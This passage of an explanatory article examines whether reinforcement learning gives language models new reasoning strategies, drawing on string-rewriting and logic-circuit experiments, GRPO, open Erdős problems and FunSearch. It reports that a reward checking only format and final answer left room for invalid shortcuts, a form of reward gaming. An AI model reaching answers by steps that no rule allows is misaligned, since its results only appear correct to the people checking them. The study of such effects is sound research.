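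Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested this idea where they could check every step. They trained a small language model from scratch on an artificial task of rewriting strings of letters. One set of rules lets the model replace "dff" with "b", "ae" with "c", and "bc" with "a". Reducing "dffae" to a single letter then takes three steps:

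1. dffae becomes bae.
2. bae becomes bc.
3. bc becomes a.

The training data contained only single-rule steps, but a model could learn to turn "bae" directly into "a", a valid shortcut that merges steps 2 and 3. It could also learn an invalid shortcut that no sequence of rules allows.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reduce long strings to a given letter within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time would have exceeded this limit on the harder problems, so the model needed shortcuts. The reward depended on the format and the final letter, not on whether each step was valid.

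Given 1,024 attempts at each of 80 new problems, the starting model solved 62.5% of the easiest ones and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. The trained model could solve problems from those two groups within 16 attempts, although it had practised only on easier ones. After about 12,500 rounds of training, shortcuts that merged successive steps became more common than steps that applied one rule.

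Since the researchers knew all the rules, they could distinguish valid shortcuts from invalid ones, the equivalent of excluding lucky guesses. Invalid shortcuts stayed rare under GRPO. They were much more common in a comparison model that learned by imitating its own successful attempts. GRPO also uses the failures. If n of the G attempts in a group succeed, and a given shortcut appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, GRPO changes its probability roughly in proportion to

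$$\frac{k^{+}}{n} - \frac{k^{-}}{G-n}$$

If four attempts succeed and twelve fail, a valid shortcut that appears in three of the successes and two of the failures scores 3/4 − 2/12 ≈ 0.58, so it becomes more common. An invalid shortcut that appears in two of the successes and nine of the failures scores 2/4 − 9/12 = −0.25, so it becomes rarer. Imitating the successes would reinforce both shortcuts, because each appears in some of them.

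The starting model's training data mattered too. Models whose data rarely contained several reductions in a row never reliably learned the shortcuts, and adding more reductions without putting them in sequence did not help. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning combines skills the model learned in earlier training.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which learned to simplify logic circuits. To stop it from relying on logic it had read about, they replaced the usual symbols with meaningless ones and taught it what each one did. They tested it on four groups of 40 problems, each group harder than the last. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems in the respective groups, with 16 attempts at each problem. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. All of the trained model's successes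 used at least one valid shortcut. It also applied a related shortcut, which no training problem had required, correctly in seven of nine circuits.

This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could do in practice. The strategies are modest, since each one compresses steps the model already knew, and the model needed them only because of the token limit. Without the limit, the starting model could in principle have solved the same problems one step at a time. A strategy that starts from a different idea would be harder to build this way, because there might be no easier problems where the model would be rewarded for learning its parts.

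Two other studies looked inside trained models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 patterns of internal activity that showed no link to reasoning early in reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end. This is evidence that the model changed internally, but a model can use a new internal pattern to carry out an old strategy. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that a model can learn the intended strategy on its training task and then revert to a brittle alternative on unfamiliar tasks. A shortcut that works in most similar circuits may therefore not work in a different subject.

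These findings are consistent with the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which suggests that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. Far beyond that limit, the model has no successes to reinforce.

### Results that are new to people

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid some of the difficulties with benchmarks. If nobody has found a solution, the training text cannot contain one, and a model is far less likely to guess a complete proof than a three-digit number. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved two of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős in a run with a fixed budget.

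One correct, previously unpublished proof is enough to show that a system can find something new to people, so the low success rate matters little. Experts or a proof-checking program can establish that a proof is correct, but earlier publication is easy to miss. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found existing papers he did not know about.

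A result can pass both checks without having come from reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Astra was trained in several stages, and its results also depend on how much computation it can use on each problem. The parts of a new proof may all be in published papers, with only the combination missing. Isolating the contribution of reinforcement learning would require testing the version of the model from before that stage on the same problems with the same computation budget, and outsiders do not have that version.

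DeepMind's FunSearch showed in 2023 that new results do not require reinforcement learning on the problem. It used a language model to write programs, scored each program automatically and put the best ones back into the prompt. It found a larger cap set (a collection of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than any previously known. The model's weights did not change during the search, so the discovery came from what the model had already learned, combined with a very large number of scored attempts.

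### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment needs training data that the researchers know completely, a task whose solution is not in those data, and the same number of attempts for each model compared. Abdulsalam and colleagues' artificial language meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet because models also make attempts during reinforcement learning.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each of 128 problems in each of 1,000 training steps, or about two million attempts in total. In the test, the starting model makes 1,024 attempts at each of 80 problems, or about 82,000. A strategy with a probability of one in a million per attempt has an 87% chance of appearing during training but only an 8% chance of appearing in the test. Researchers might conclude that the starting model can't produce the strategy when it only had fewer attempts. A fair comparison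 would give the starting model two million attempts at the training problems, without letting it learn from them.

If the starting model finds the strategy within those two million attempts, reinforcement learning has probably made a rare strategy common. If only the trained model finds it, training has produced a strategy that the starting model could not find in that many attempts. Researchers could check records of each stage of training to see whether the parts of the strategy became common before the whole, as in the calculation with two parts. Another group of models would receive demonstrations of the strategy. If the strategy appeared only in this group, whichever kind of training was used, the model could carry it out but could not find it without demonstrations.

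To test whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new strategies, researchers would have to check every successful solution step by step. They would also have to repeat the experiment several times, because one lucky attempt early in a run could decide the outcome, and use tasks that require a different idea rather than a shorter version of known steps.

Researchers could test whether the result holds for ordinary language by removing one proof technique from a large collection of text, keeping the simpler facts it relies on, and training a model on what remains. Paraphrases and disguised examples would be hard to remove completely, so they could check the removal by training a second model on the full text. If both models used the technique equally often before reinforcement learning, either the removal probably failed or neither model learned the technique from the text.
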